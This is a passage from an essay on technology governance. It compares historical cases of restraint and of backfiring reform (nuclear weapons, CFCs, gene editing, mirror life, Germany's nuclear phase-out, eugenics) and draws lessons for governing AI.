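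Somebody also needs the authority to change the rules wherever the technology is used. Louisiana passed a steamboat law in 1834, but a federal court refused to apply it to a boat whose route to Pittsburgh ran through the waters of ten states. Congress could regulate the whole route. There is no world legislature to regulate air travel, but countries that want their airlines to fly abroad have a strong incentive to accept common standards, whereas a government developing a secret weapon has no such incentive.

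Above all, people survived the early accidents and could use what they learned. Suppose a technology has twenty hidden flaws, and people discover each one only when it causes an accident. If each accident kills a hundred people, 2,000 people die before the technology is safe. But if each accident has a 5 percent chance of destroying civilization, civilization has only about a 36 percent chance of surviving all twenty. Better investigators would not improve those odds, because they start work after the accident.

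It is also hard to tell from experience how dangerous such a technology is. Airlines had seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, according to Airline Ratings' *Airline Safety Report for 2024* (2025). With so many flights, even a small change in risk shows up within a few years. Nuclear-armed states have gone 81 years without a nuclear war, but if the risk had been 3.6 percent every year, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of lasting that long. The record therefore doesn't rule out an annual risk high enough to make war more likely than not within twenty years.

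For technologies like these, people have to learn from tests and near misses instead. The Franklin Institute could learn from bursting boilers in a quarry because a test boiler fails in much the same way as one on a boat. Engineers can't run such a test when the danger appears only at full scale, as it would in a war between two nuclear powers. Near misses are more promising, but people have to share them. An American pilot who makes a dangerous mistake can report it to NASA, and other airlines can learn from it within weeks. The Soviet government kept its 1983 false missile alarm secret, and the public first heard of it in the 1990s.

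## Historical comparison: technologies that were held back

Safety laws for steamboats and airliners let people keep using the technology. When even one disaster would be unacceptable, the alternative is *restraint*, a decision not to develop or use a technology despite a strong incentive to do so. Showing that the incentive was strong is difficult. Governments and companies often drop projects because they cost too much or don't work, and counting those cases would exaggerate how common restraint is.

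### Looking for resisted temptations

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a small group that studies the future of AI, counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to other people. The researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then study the promising ones in detail. This is a sensible way to find examples, but it can't show how often people resist temptation, because the researchers were looking for cases where people did.

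Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases for AI Impacts: geoengineering, human challenge trials and the retreat from nuclear power. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Yet climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments, partly on the grounds that nobody has shown the method to be safe. Showing that it is safe would be hard without experiments. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation called off a Harvard balloon flight that would only have tested equipment, after Sámi leaders and environmental groups objected.

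A few people can maintain or break a norm like this. AI Impacts reports that after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. The norm may be weakening again, since the start-up Stardust raised $60 million in 2025 to develop the technology.

In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, rather than waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran one for Covid-19 until regulators had approved several vaccines. Ethics boards rarely allow these trials. AI Impacts suggests that regulators are so cautious partly because the public blames them if they approve something that goes wrong, but seldom notices the lives they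 could have saved by approving something sooner.

AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is whether anyone had a strong incentive not to hold back. Pfizer would not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier, since demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. Geoengineering is a better example of a strong incentive. By the group's estimates, a country that received 1 percent of the benefits would gain $10 billion to $100 billion a year, which is at least as much as the whole program would cost. But those estimates leave out the blame the country would get for any drought that followed.

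*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, surveys a broader range of cases. Some are delays unrelated to danger. For example, English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other cases are closer to restraint. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up work on radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built.

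Maas found that cost, bureaucratic infighting and diplomatic haggling ended many projects, and that people stopped only a few mainly because of the risks, a treaty or public pressure. He still thinks there was more restraint than rational self-interest would predict, but self-interest seems enough to explain some of his examples. Probably no target would have required Teller's bomb, and nuclear-powered aircraft lost most of their purpose once long-range missiles arrived. Such cases are good evidence that people don't build everything they can, but they don't show that states will turn down a large advantage.

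### The plan to give up the bomb

Physicists first tried to hold back nuclear weapons by keeping fission research secret. From 1939 Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish it, and by 1940 American journals were withholding papers on the subject. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a study by Katja Grace which found that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success. The lack of publications also aroused suspicion. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed it and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb.

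In March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, the American government's Acheson-Lilienthal report recommended an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations, adding that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied that the Americans should destroy their bombs first. Each government was asking the other to bear the risk of stopping alone. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

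In a 2021 study of the episode, the historian Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that the shock of the bomb made people take seriously, for a few years, proposals that would normally have looked naive. They attribute the plan's failure to growing hostility between the superpowers, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and political maneuvering in Washington. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whose work Hatz also reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

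A fairer plan might have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945, and international inspectors would have needed to travel freely in one of the most closed countries in the world.

### Why most countries have no bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Maas counts some 31 to 38 countries that began or considered nuclear weapons programs. If those nine are among them, roughly three-quarters gave up.

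Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested a bomb by 1967 promise to negotiate toward disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear powers small. The treaty also required much less of the superpowers than the Baruch Plan would have, since they kept their weapons.

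The treaty was probably only part of the reason. West Germany, Japan and South Korea had an American promise of protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to stop when it discovered their weapons programs in the 1970s. For these countries, a powerful ally's weapons were a fairly good substitute for their own, although the founders of Mechanize say that nuclear weapons had no substitute. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four had dangerous enemies and doubted that anyone else would protect them.

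South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, so it may have given up less than people suppose. Still, its experience is unlikely to encourage other governments to disarm.

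### Why nobody has used one since 1945

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a norm against using nuclear weapons helped prevent nuclear war. She compares American decisions about Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. In 1945 few officials saw the bomb as fundamentally different from other weapons. In March 1953, according to National Security Council minutes, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on using the bomb. By 1991 senior officials hardly considered a nuclear attack on Iraq. In Tannenwald's account, antinuclear movements and countries without the bomb first made its use politically costly, and later officials came to think of it as wrong.

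The usual rival explanation is deterrence: leaders held back because they feared retaliation. This is convincing for the United States and the Soviet Union, but it doesn't explain restraint toward Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf. Argentina had no nuclear weapons either when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. Britain did, so Argentina's generals evidently expected Britain not to use them.

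Leaders may also have had practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons. Accurate conventional weapons can now destroy many targets that once seemed to require a nuclear bomb. The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers to call non-use a tradition, which leaders follow largely to protect their reputations and avoid setting a precedent. We can't fully separate these motives using the records, because an official who opposes a strike on military grounds may also mention morality.

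Luck also played some part, since a taboo among officials in Washington would not have stopped a Soviet submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges around the submarine. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

Deterrence probably best explains why nuclear powers haven't fought a nuclear war with each other. The norm against using nuclear weapons does more to explain why they have spared countries that couldn't retaliate. If that norm depends mainly on officials, as the surveys of Americans suggest, it depends on a small group whose members change with every government.

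### From 70,000 warheads to 12,000

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,240 in January 2025, including some waiting to be dismantled. The total fell by more than 80 percent, and much of that fall followed a change of Soviet leader.

Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. That summer he stopped Soviet nuclear tests, and he kept the moratorium for a year and a half while the United States continued to test. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, and in July his government let American scientists set up seismometers near its main test site. At Reykjavik in October, he and President Reagan came close to agreeing on abolition but disagreed over Reagan's plan for missile defenses. Their treaty of December 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846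 of them and the United States 846, and each country let the other's inspectors verify this.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that economic decline left Soviet leaders little choice. The armed forces consumed perhaps 15 to 20 percent of national output, growth had slowed, and the price of oil, the country's main export, collapsed in 1986. Economic decline explains why any Soviet leader would have wanted relief from the arms race, but it is a much weaker explanation of what Gorbachev did. Nuclear weapons were cheaper than the huge conventional army, and his two predecessors had faced nearly the same economy without making comparable concessions. North Korea has kept building nuclear bombs despite being far poorer than the Soviet Union was in the 1980s.

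Gorbachev's intentions probably made a large difference to when the cuts began and how far they went. He also needed a willing partner, and Reagan too had a horror of nuclear weapons. But the two sides cut most of the warheads after the Cold War ended, when they had much less reason to keep them. The cuts were also easier than giving up the bomb altogether, since a few hundred surviving warheads could devastate either country. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and China's arsenal is growing.

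### CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. Every country has since joined, and they have phased out nearly 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty controls.

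DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had resisted regulation for years. It changed its position in 1986, when it was developing possible replacements and expected to profit from them. CFCs made up only a small part of its revenue. The treaty then gave the whole industry a reason to invest in replacements, because companies knew there would be a market for them. Policy helped to produce the substitute, as it did with renewable energy.

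The treaty's designers also changed countries' incentives to join. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 rich members paid poor ones to help them switch. Once most of the large economies had joined, a country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and customers for CFCs, so the agreement was largely self-enforcing.

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about 25 percent since 2012, although every country had reported production close to zero. Other researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal factories, and the emissions soon fell. Few technologies are so easy to check, because anyone who makes CFCs in bulk leaks a gas that lasts for decades and spreads around the world.

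### Gene splicing, cloning and edited babies

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about putting genes from tumor viruses into bacteria that can live in the human gut. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the risk. For the more dangerous experiments, they wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

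The American government turned the precautions into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them as time passed without the feared accidents. By 1982 people with diabetes could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria. Asilomar is a good precedent for pausing briefly to work out how to proceed, but a poor one for giving up a technology. The scientists knew they would get to do most of their experiments, and many of them hoped that regulating themselves would keep legislators from doing it.

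The restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, after 277 attempts, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people, though the United States has no federal ban. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so the technical obstacles have shrunk, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Human cloning offers little benefit, since most people who can't have children would rather use ordinary fertility treatment.

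In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He had told several American scientists about his plans, and none stopped him. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, partly because doctors already had safer ways to keep a father from passing on the virus. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such experiments a crime.

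The outrage seems to have deterred imitators for some years, but it depended on one man's wish for publicity, and a more discreet scientist might still be undetected. Interest is also reviving. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced $30 million in funding to study how to edit embryos safely to produce children. The same year, several scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on the practice.

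### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of DNA and builds its proteins almost entirely from the same form of amino acids. Scientists may one day be able to build a bacterium from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without provoking much of a response. Organisms that eat ordinary bacteria might not be able to eat it either.

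In December 2024 a group of scientists warned of the dangers of mirror life in the journal *Science* and in a 299-page technical report. They asked funders not to support research on it and asked scientists to pause such research, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI 2025). The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarizes the concerns, including the risk that escaped mirror bacteria would invade whole ecosystems. Kate Adamala, who signed the warning, had been trying to make a mirror cell and gave it up.

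Some scientists disagree. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that a mirror bacterium would be at a severe disadvantage and wouldn't survive well. He also doubts the value of raising the alarm so early. But raising it early is a large part of why the pause has been possible. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the technology 10 to 30 years away, so nobody yet has a product or a laboratory to lose. The geneticist George Church, however, thinks a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

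Two years after the warning, the pause seems to be holding. BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be trying to create mirror organisms, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Formal rules have come more slowly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

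The United States has gone further, prohibiting federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms in a policy of July 20, 2026 (United States Government, 2026). The prohibition is in a footnote, and according to another footnote, stopping privately funded research would require new legislation. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, no government had passed a law against mirror life as of September 2026, and scientists were still divided over whether to ban the research at this stage.

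An international group is drafting recommendations for governments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists four co-chairs, one of whom heads an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This is encouraging because a ban that excluded China would achieve little.

Deciding exactly what to ban will be difficult. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, written for the European Commission in October 2026, describes a continuum from single mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs, through mirror genomes and protein-making machinery, to a complete organism. Each step has its own uses and makes the next one easier. John Glass, another of the scientists behind the warning, told Noema that he could imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life and keep it safely contained. Some of the same scientists wrote in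 Think Global Health that self-restraint is not enough, because once the technology exists, it will be hard to stop someone determined to misuse it.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares these cases. Most of its entries are rough judgments.

| Case | Incentive to proceed | Substitute | Who could proceed | Ease of detection | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Very large | None | The United States, and soon the Soviet Union | Poor without inspectors | It never began |
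| Acquiring nuclear weapons | Large for countries with dangerous enemies | A nuclear ally | Dozens of countries | Fairly good, but Iraq hid a program until 1991 | Since 1970 for most countries |
| Using nuclear weapons | Large in a few wars | Conventional weapons | Nine countries today | Immediate | 81 years |
| CFCs | Moderate | New chemicals within a few years | Chemical companies in many countries | Very good | Since 1987, with some cheating |
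| Gene splicing | Large for scientists | Safer versions of the experiments | Many laboratories | Poor | About seven months, then rules |
| Human cloning | Small | Fertility treatment | Some skilled laboratories | Poor | About 30 years |
| Gene-edited babies | Small but growing | Screening embryos | Many laboratories | Poor | Broken in 2018 |
| Geoengineering experiments | Large for the world, unclear for any one country | Cutting emissions | Many countries and some companies | Good for large projects | Decades, but weakening |
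| Covid-19 challenge trials | Large for the public, small for companies | Ordinary trials | A few companies and governments | Very good, since they need approval | About a year |
| Mirror life | Small so far | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Nobody yet | Uncertain | Since December 2024 |

Restraint usually lasted when the people who had to hold back had little to gain by going ahead, or could get most of what they wanted another way. This was true of cloning, CFCs and the countries that relied on an American guarantee, but not of the superpowers in 1946.

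Fewer of the successes had good detection. Nobody can easily see what a fertility clinic is doing, yet the restraint on cloning has held for a generation because few people want to break it. Detection matters much more when the temptation is strong. Countries that give up nuclear weapons want to know whether their neighbors are secretly building them, and inspections have grown more intrusive since Iraq's program came to light. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a possible new way to detect mirror organisms, but detecting one after someone has made it may be too late.

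A small number of decision-makers helps, but it isn't enough. Two governments could have agreed on the Baruch Plan and didn't, while the restraint on acquiring nuclear weapons covers nearly two hundred countries. Control over a bottleneck seems to matter more, whether that is research funding, publication, enriched uranium or access to a large market. Biologists depend on grants and their peers' good opinion, so a norm among them can work quickly and without a law, though it has less power over a privately funded start-up.

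Timing also helped in several cases. The scientists at Asilomar acted before a biotechnology industry existed, and others warned about mirror life before anyone had created it. Collingridge's dilemma was less severe in these cases because scientists could predict a serious danger from what they already knew. They may have been too cautious, as they were with gene splicing, which their caution delayed by a few months.

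Drezner's complaint about Ding's theory also applies to this comparison. It is easy to call an incentive small after people have resisted it. In 1963, for example, Kennedy had good reasons to think many more countries would want nuclear weapons than ended up building them.

### The cases that are missing

Any list of technologies that were held back leaves out cases that nobody recorded. Maas points out that people remember new weapons and broken treaties but rarely remember a weapon that a committee quietly rejected. Later writers may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

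Secret violations are also missing, or historians count those cases as successful restraint. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its program. A table like this one compiled in 1980 would probably have listed biological weapons as a case of restraint.

These two errors have opposite effects. Suppose people had a strong reason to build 100 dangerous technologies, and they built 80 and held back 20. If half of the 20 left no record, historians know of 90 cases and conclude that restraint succeeded in 11 percent of them. If builders also kept 10 of the 80 secret while the world believed they had stopped, historians count 20 successes in 90 cases, or 22 percent, which is close to the true 20 percent only by accident. Nobody knows how large either error is, so these cases can show that restraint is possible and suggest what helps it,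 but they can't give the odds that the next attempt will succeed.

### Nuclear history as a guide to AI

AI governance researchers use nuclear history more than any of the other cases. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it, some about the early years of the bomb and others about deterrence, international agencies or the regulation of nuclear power.

Critics object that the two technologies are too different for the comparison to be useful. A nuclear weapon is one kind of device, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead its development, software is harder to find than uranium, and no event has yet united governments as Hiroshima briefly did. Hatz replies that even where the two differ, the comparison can give researchers concepts for thinking about rivalry, help them avoid plans that have failed before, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For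 example, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that a rival will reject any agreement that locks in one country's lead.

This defense is reasonable but partly circular. Hatz included only works that engage with nuclear history in some depth and make recommendations about AI, which probably excluded scholars who had examined the comparison and found it useless. A review of how people use an analogy also can't show whether the lessons they draw are correct. Several works rely on one or two episodes, and Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the Baruch Plan is a single case.

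The most practical idea in the review is to monitor bottlenecks. Inspectors can track enriched uranium even though they can't watch every physicist, and several researchers want governments to track advanced computer chips in a similar way. Mauricio Baker, who studied how countries verify nuclear treaties, thinks checks on chips could make an AI agreement about as verifiable as some nuclear ones if people develop the methods in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues support controls on chips but point out two weaknesses in the comparison with uranium. Chips don't give off radiation that inspectors could detect, and once a company has trained a model, anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

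## Cases and theory of deliberate change that makes outcomes worse

The fifth link in the argument is that people can foresee the effects of a change well enough for it to help on balance. The sociologist Robert Merton discussed why they so often can't in his 1936 paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*.

Ignorance is the most obvious cause Merton gives, since people usually have to act before they could learn everything relevant. They also make errors, often by assuming that whatever worked last time will work again. Some want the immediate result so much that they don't think about later ones. Others feel that their values require them to act regardless of the consequences, and the results then undermine those values. In Merton's example, taken from Max Weber, the Puritans felt a duty to work hard and spend little, which made them rich and therefore less puritanical.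 Finally, a public prediction can change what happens. Marx's forecast that workers would grow ever poorer encouraged them to organize, which helped prevent it.

Merton also pointed out that failures are hard to judge afterward, because a bad result may have had another cause and because people revise their account of what they were trying to do. For example, a rider thrown from his horse might say that he was simply dismounting.

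The economist Albert Hirschman was more suspicious of the people who forecast such failures. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988) sorts attacks on reform into three standard objections. The *perversity* objection is that a reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want, as when critics of the English Poor Laws said that relief created poverty by encouraging idleness. The *futility* objection is that it will make only superficial changes. The *jeopardy* objection is that it will endanger an earlier gain, as when opponents of wider voting rights said that democracy would destroy individual liberty. The first two objections contradict each other, so different critics generally make them.

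### A treaty and a secret weapons program

In November 1969 the United States announced it would give up biological weapons. Britain had already proposed a treaty to ban them, and countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The Soviet Union signed it too, while building up a program that eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. If the treaty encouraged that buildup, it had the opposite of its intended effect.

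The dates count against this explanation. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet program began in 1928 and that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved its massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before anyone signed the treaty. The dates don't quite settle the matter, because the Soviet government had dropped its opposition to a treaty earlier in 1971 and knew that one was likely.

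The Soviet motives are better evidence. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, finds that much of the pressure behind the decision came from scientists. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and leading members of the Academy of Sciences wanted money for genetic engineering. They had little interest in weapons, but they knew that the surest way to get a large investment was to tell the leadership that the Americans were ahead. The armed forces were eager to match any new American technology, and an existing weapons program gave the scientists allies. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision and mentions the treaty only in the last, which concerns secrecy.

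Zilinskas suggests that the American decision to stop may even have strengthened the case of some Soviet defense officials, who thought biological weapons were pointless for a country with so many nuclear ones. The general in charge of the Soviet program probably replied that the Americans had merely moved their work into companies and universities.

Until mid-1971 the FBI and the US Army had been spreading much the same story, using a double agent to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that the United States still had a secret program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, reports their view that the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that it made no difference to the decision. If it did,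 the harm came from the deception rather than the treaty.

So the treaty probably didn't cause the Soviet expansion, but it was badly designed to prevent it. The two superpowers removed Britain's proposed on-site inspections and ban on research from the final text. The treaty may also have made the Soviet weapons more dangerous by making them secret, because a secret arsenal can't deter anyone and is useful only if somebody intends to use it. But the treaty gave Britain and the United States grounds to complain after a defector told them about the program in 1989. In 1990 and 1991 they pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program but denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but Russia never opened its three main military laboratories to inspectors.

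### Germany's reactors

After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the German government immediately closed almost half of the country's nuclear reactors and set a deadline of 2022 for closing the rest. It wanted to protect people from a similar accident. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly records and machine learning to estimate how power stations would have operated if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2019 working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), estimated that air pollution from the extra coal was killing 1,100 people a year and that the total cost of the phase-out was about $12 billion a year.

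More than 70 percent of that cost came from the deaths. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* gives the pollution cost as $8.7 billion, or about $7.9 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value the economists put on a life. The version they published in 2022 lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, has a higher estimate of 24,000 premature deaths, or about 1,600 a year over the fifteen years since Fukushima.

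Germany burned much less coal in 2023 than in 2011, because wind and solar power grew quickly. The claim is that coal use would have fallen faster if the reactors had kept running. But a 2002 law already required them to close by the early 2020s, and Angela Merkel's government had extended their lives only in 2010, a few months before Fukushima led it to reverse the extension. If a later government would have returned to the old timetable anyway, the 2011 decision caused fewer of the deaths.

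Even so, the phase-out is hard to justify. If a German reactor accident eventually killed 10,000 people, slightly more than the World Health Organization projected for Chernobyl, one would have to happen about every nine years to match the 1,100 deaths a year from the extra coal. An accident would also force people out of their homes and ruin land, but Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate its risk or cost to justify the decision.

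This is probably a real perverse effect, since a policy meant to save lives seems to have increased deaths. It was also foreseeable, because doctors have known for decades that coal smoke kills. But those deaths happen one at a time in hospitals, and nobody can tell which patients would otherwise have lived. Steamboat explosions pushed Congress toward a good law because everyone could see the victims, but the same preference for visible dangers seems to have produced a bad law in Germany.

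### Eugenics

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of the human population by selective breeding. By the 1920s its supporters had included the economist John Maynard Keynes, former president Theodore Roosevelt, and many biologists and Protestant ministers. Most of them saw it as a humane and modern reform that would spare future generations disease and poverty.

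Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one, allowing the state to sterilize a young woman named Carrie Buck. Officials had called Buck, her mother and her baby daughter feeble-minded. The daughter later made the honor roll at school, and the legal historian Paul Lombardo found that Buck's foster family had sent her to an institution after a relative of theirs raped her.

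Doctors sterilized more than 60,000 Americans under eugenics laws, about 20,000 of them in California. Sweden sterilized about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975. Many of them signed a consent form, some under pressure. Germany's 1933 law, which drew on an American model, led to about 400,000 sterilizations. The Nazi government then murdered more than 200,000 disabled people, with the help of some of the same doctors.

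The laws clearly caused the sterilizations, since surgeons operated because officials ordered them to. Britain also had an active eugenics movement, but the House of Commons rejected a sterilization bill in 1931 and the country never had a comparable program. It is harder to establish how far eugenics caused the Nazi killings. Prussian officials had drafted a voluntary sterilization law in 1932, but sterilization became compulsory only under the Nazi dictatorship, which then went on to murder.

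The policy could not have worked even on its own terms. Suppose a condition appears only in people who inherit two copies of a gene, and the gene's frequency in the population is *q*. Then *q*² of the population have the condition. If none of them has children, the frequency after *n* generations is

*q*ₙ = *q* / (1 + *nq*).

If 1 person in 100 has the condition, *q* is 0.1, and another 18 in 100 carry one copy without showing signs of it. Sterilizing everyone affected would take about 22 generations, or more than 500 years, to reduce the condition to 1 person in 1,000. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published a similar calculation in 1917, ten years before the Supreme Court's decision. Most of the conditions the laws covered were not due to a single gene, and some were only poverty or bad luck.

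Hirschman's futility objection would therefore have been correct, but it does not address the worst part of eugenics, which was operating on people against their will. That would have been wrong even if the genetics had been sound. The reformers' main mistake was in their values, and a better forecast would not have corrected it. The approval of educated people did not prevent this mistake, and the Catholic Church, which many progressives thought backward, was among the strongest opponents of eugenics. Anyone who wants to make moral enhancement compulsory, as Persson and Savulescu proposed in 2008, should explain why experts deserve more trust this time.

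The sterilization laws also stayed in force long after respectable opinion had stopped supporting them. North Carolina sterilized about 7,600 people, most of them after 1945, when Nazi Germany's crimes were already widely known. This fits Freitas-Groff's finding that laws often survive because few people revisit them.

### Warnings that may have started a race

People who are warned that a technology will be dangerously powerful also learn that it will be powerful. In a 1999 memo, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily someone could make them. Critics of the AI safety movement think its warnings had a similar effect on entrepreneurs.

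The founders' own statements give some support for this. Shane Legg was worried about the dangers of advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He and Demis Hassabis met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference organized by the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning for years that such systems might kill everyone. In 2014 Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Several OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put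 more emphasis on safety.

These statements are weaker evidence than they seem. Fear of a disaster is a more flattering motive than money or ambition, and the founders had reasons to emphasize it to the public and to the researchers they wanted to hire. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky was also partly a tease, since he was crediting a man who wanted to stop AI with doing more than anyone to speed it up.

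The technical advances also came from researchers who were not responding to warnings about extinction. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto showed how well large neural networks could recognize images, and in 2017 Google researchers published the design behind today's language models. Google was already spending heavily on AI, and Dafoe's argument about cheap computing implies that some other company would have built large models before long.

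However, competition can affect outcomes even when the invention is inevitable. If the warnings led to two or three additional serious competitors, each company had less time to test its systems before a rival released something better. The same warnings persuaded many people to work on making AI safe, and there is no good way to calculate the net effect. The warnings very probably influenced who founded the leading companies, but the case that they brought powerful AI forward by more than a few years is much weaker.

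### How often deliberate change works

These four cases can't show how often reforms do harm, because people remember them for what went wrong. Trials of ordinary social programs give a better idea. In 1987 the American sociologist Peter Rossi, who had spent much of his career evaluating such programs, proposed an "iron law" that the expected measured net effect of a large social program is zero. He added that better studies were more likely to find no effect, and that programs designed to change individuals were especially likely to fail.

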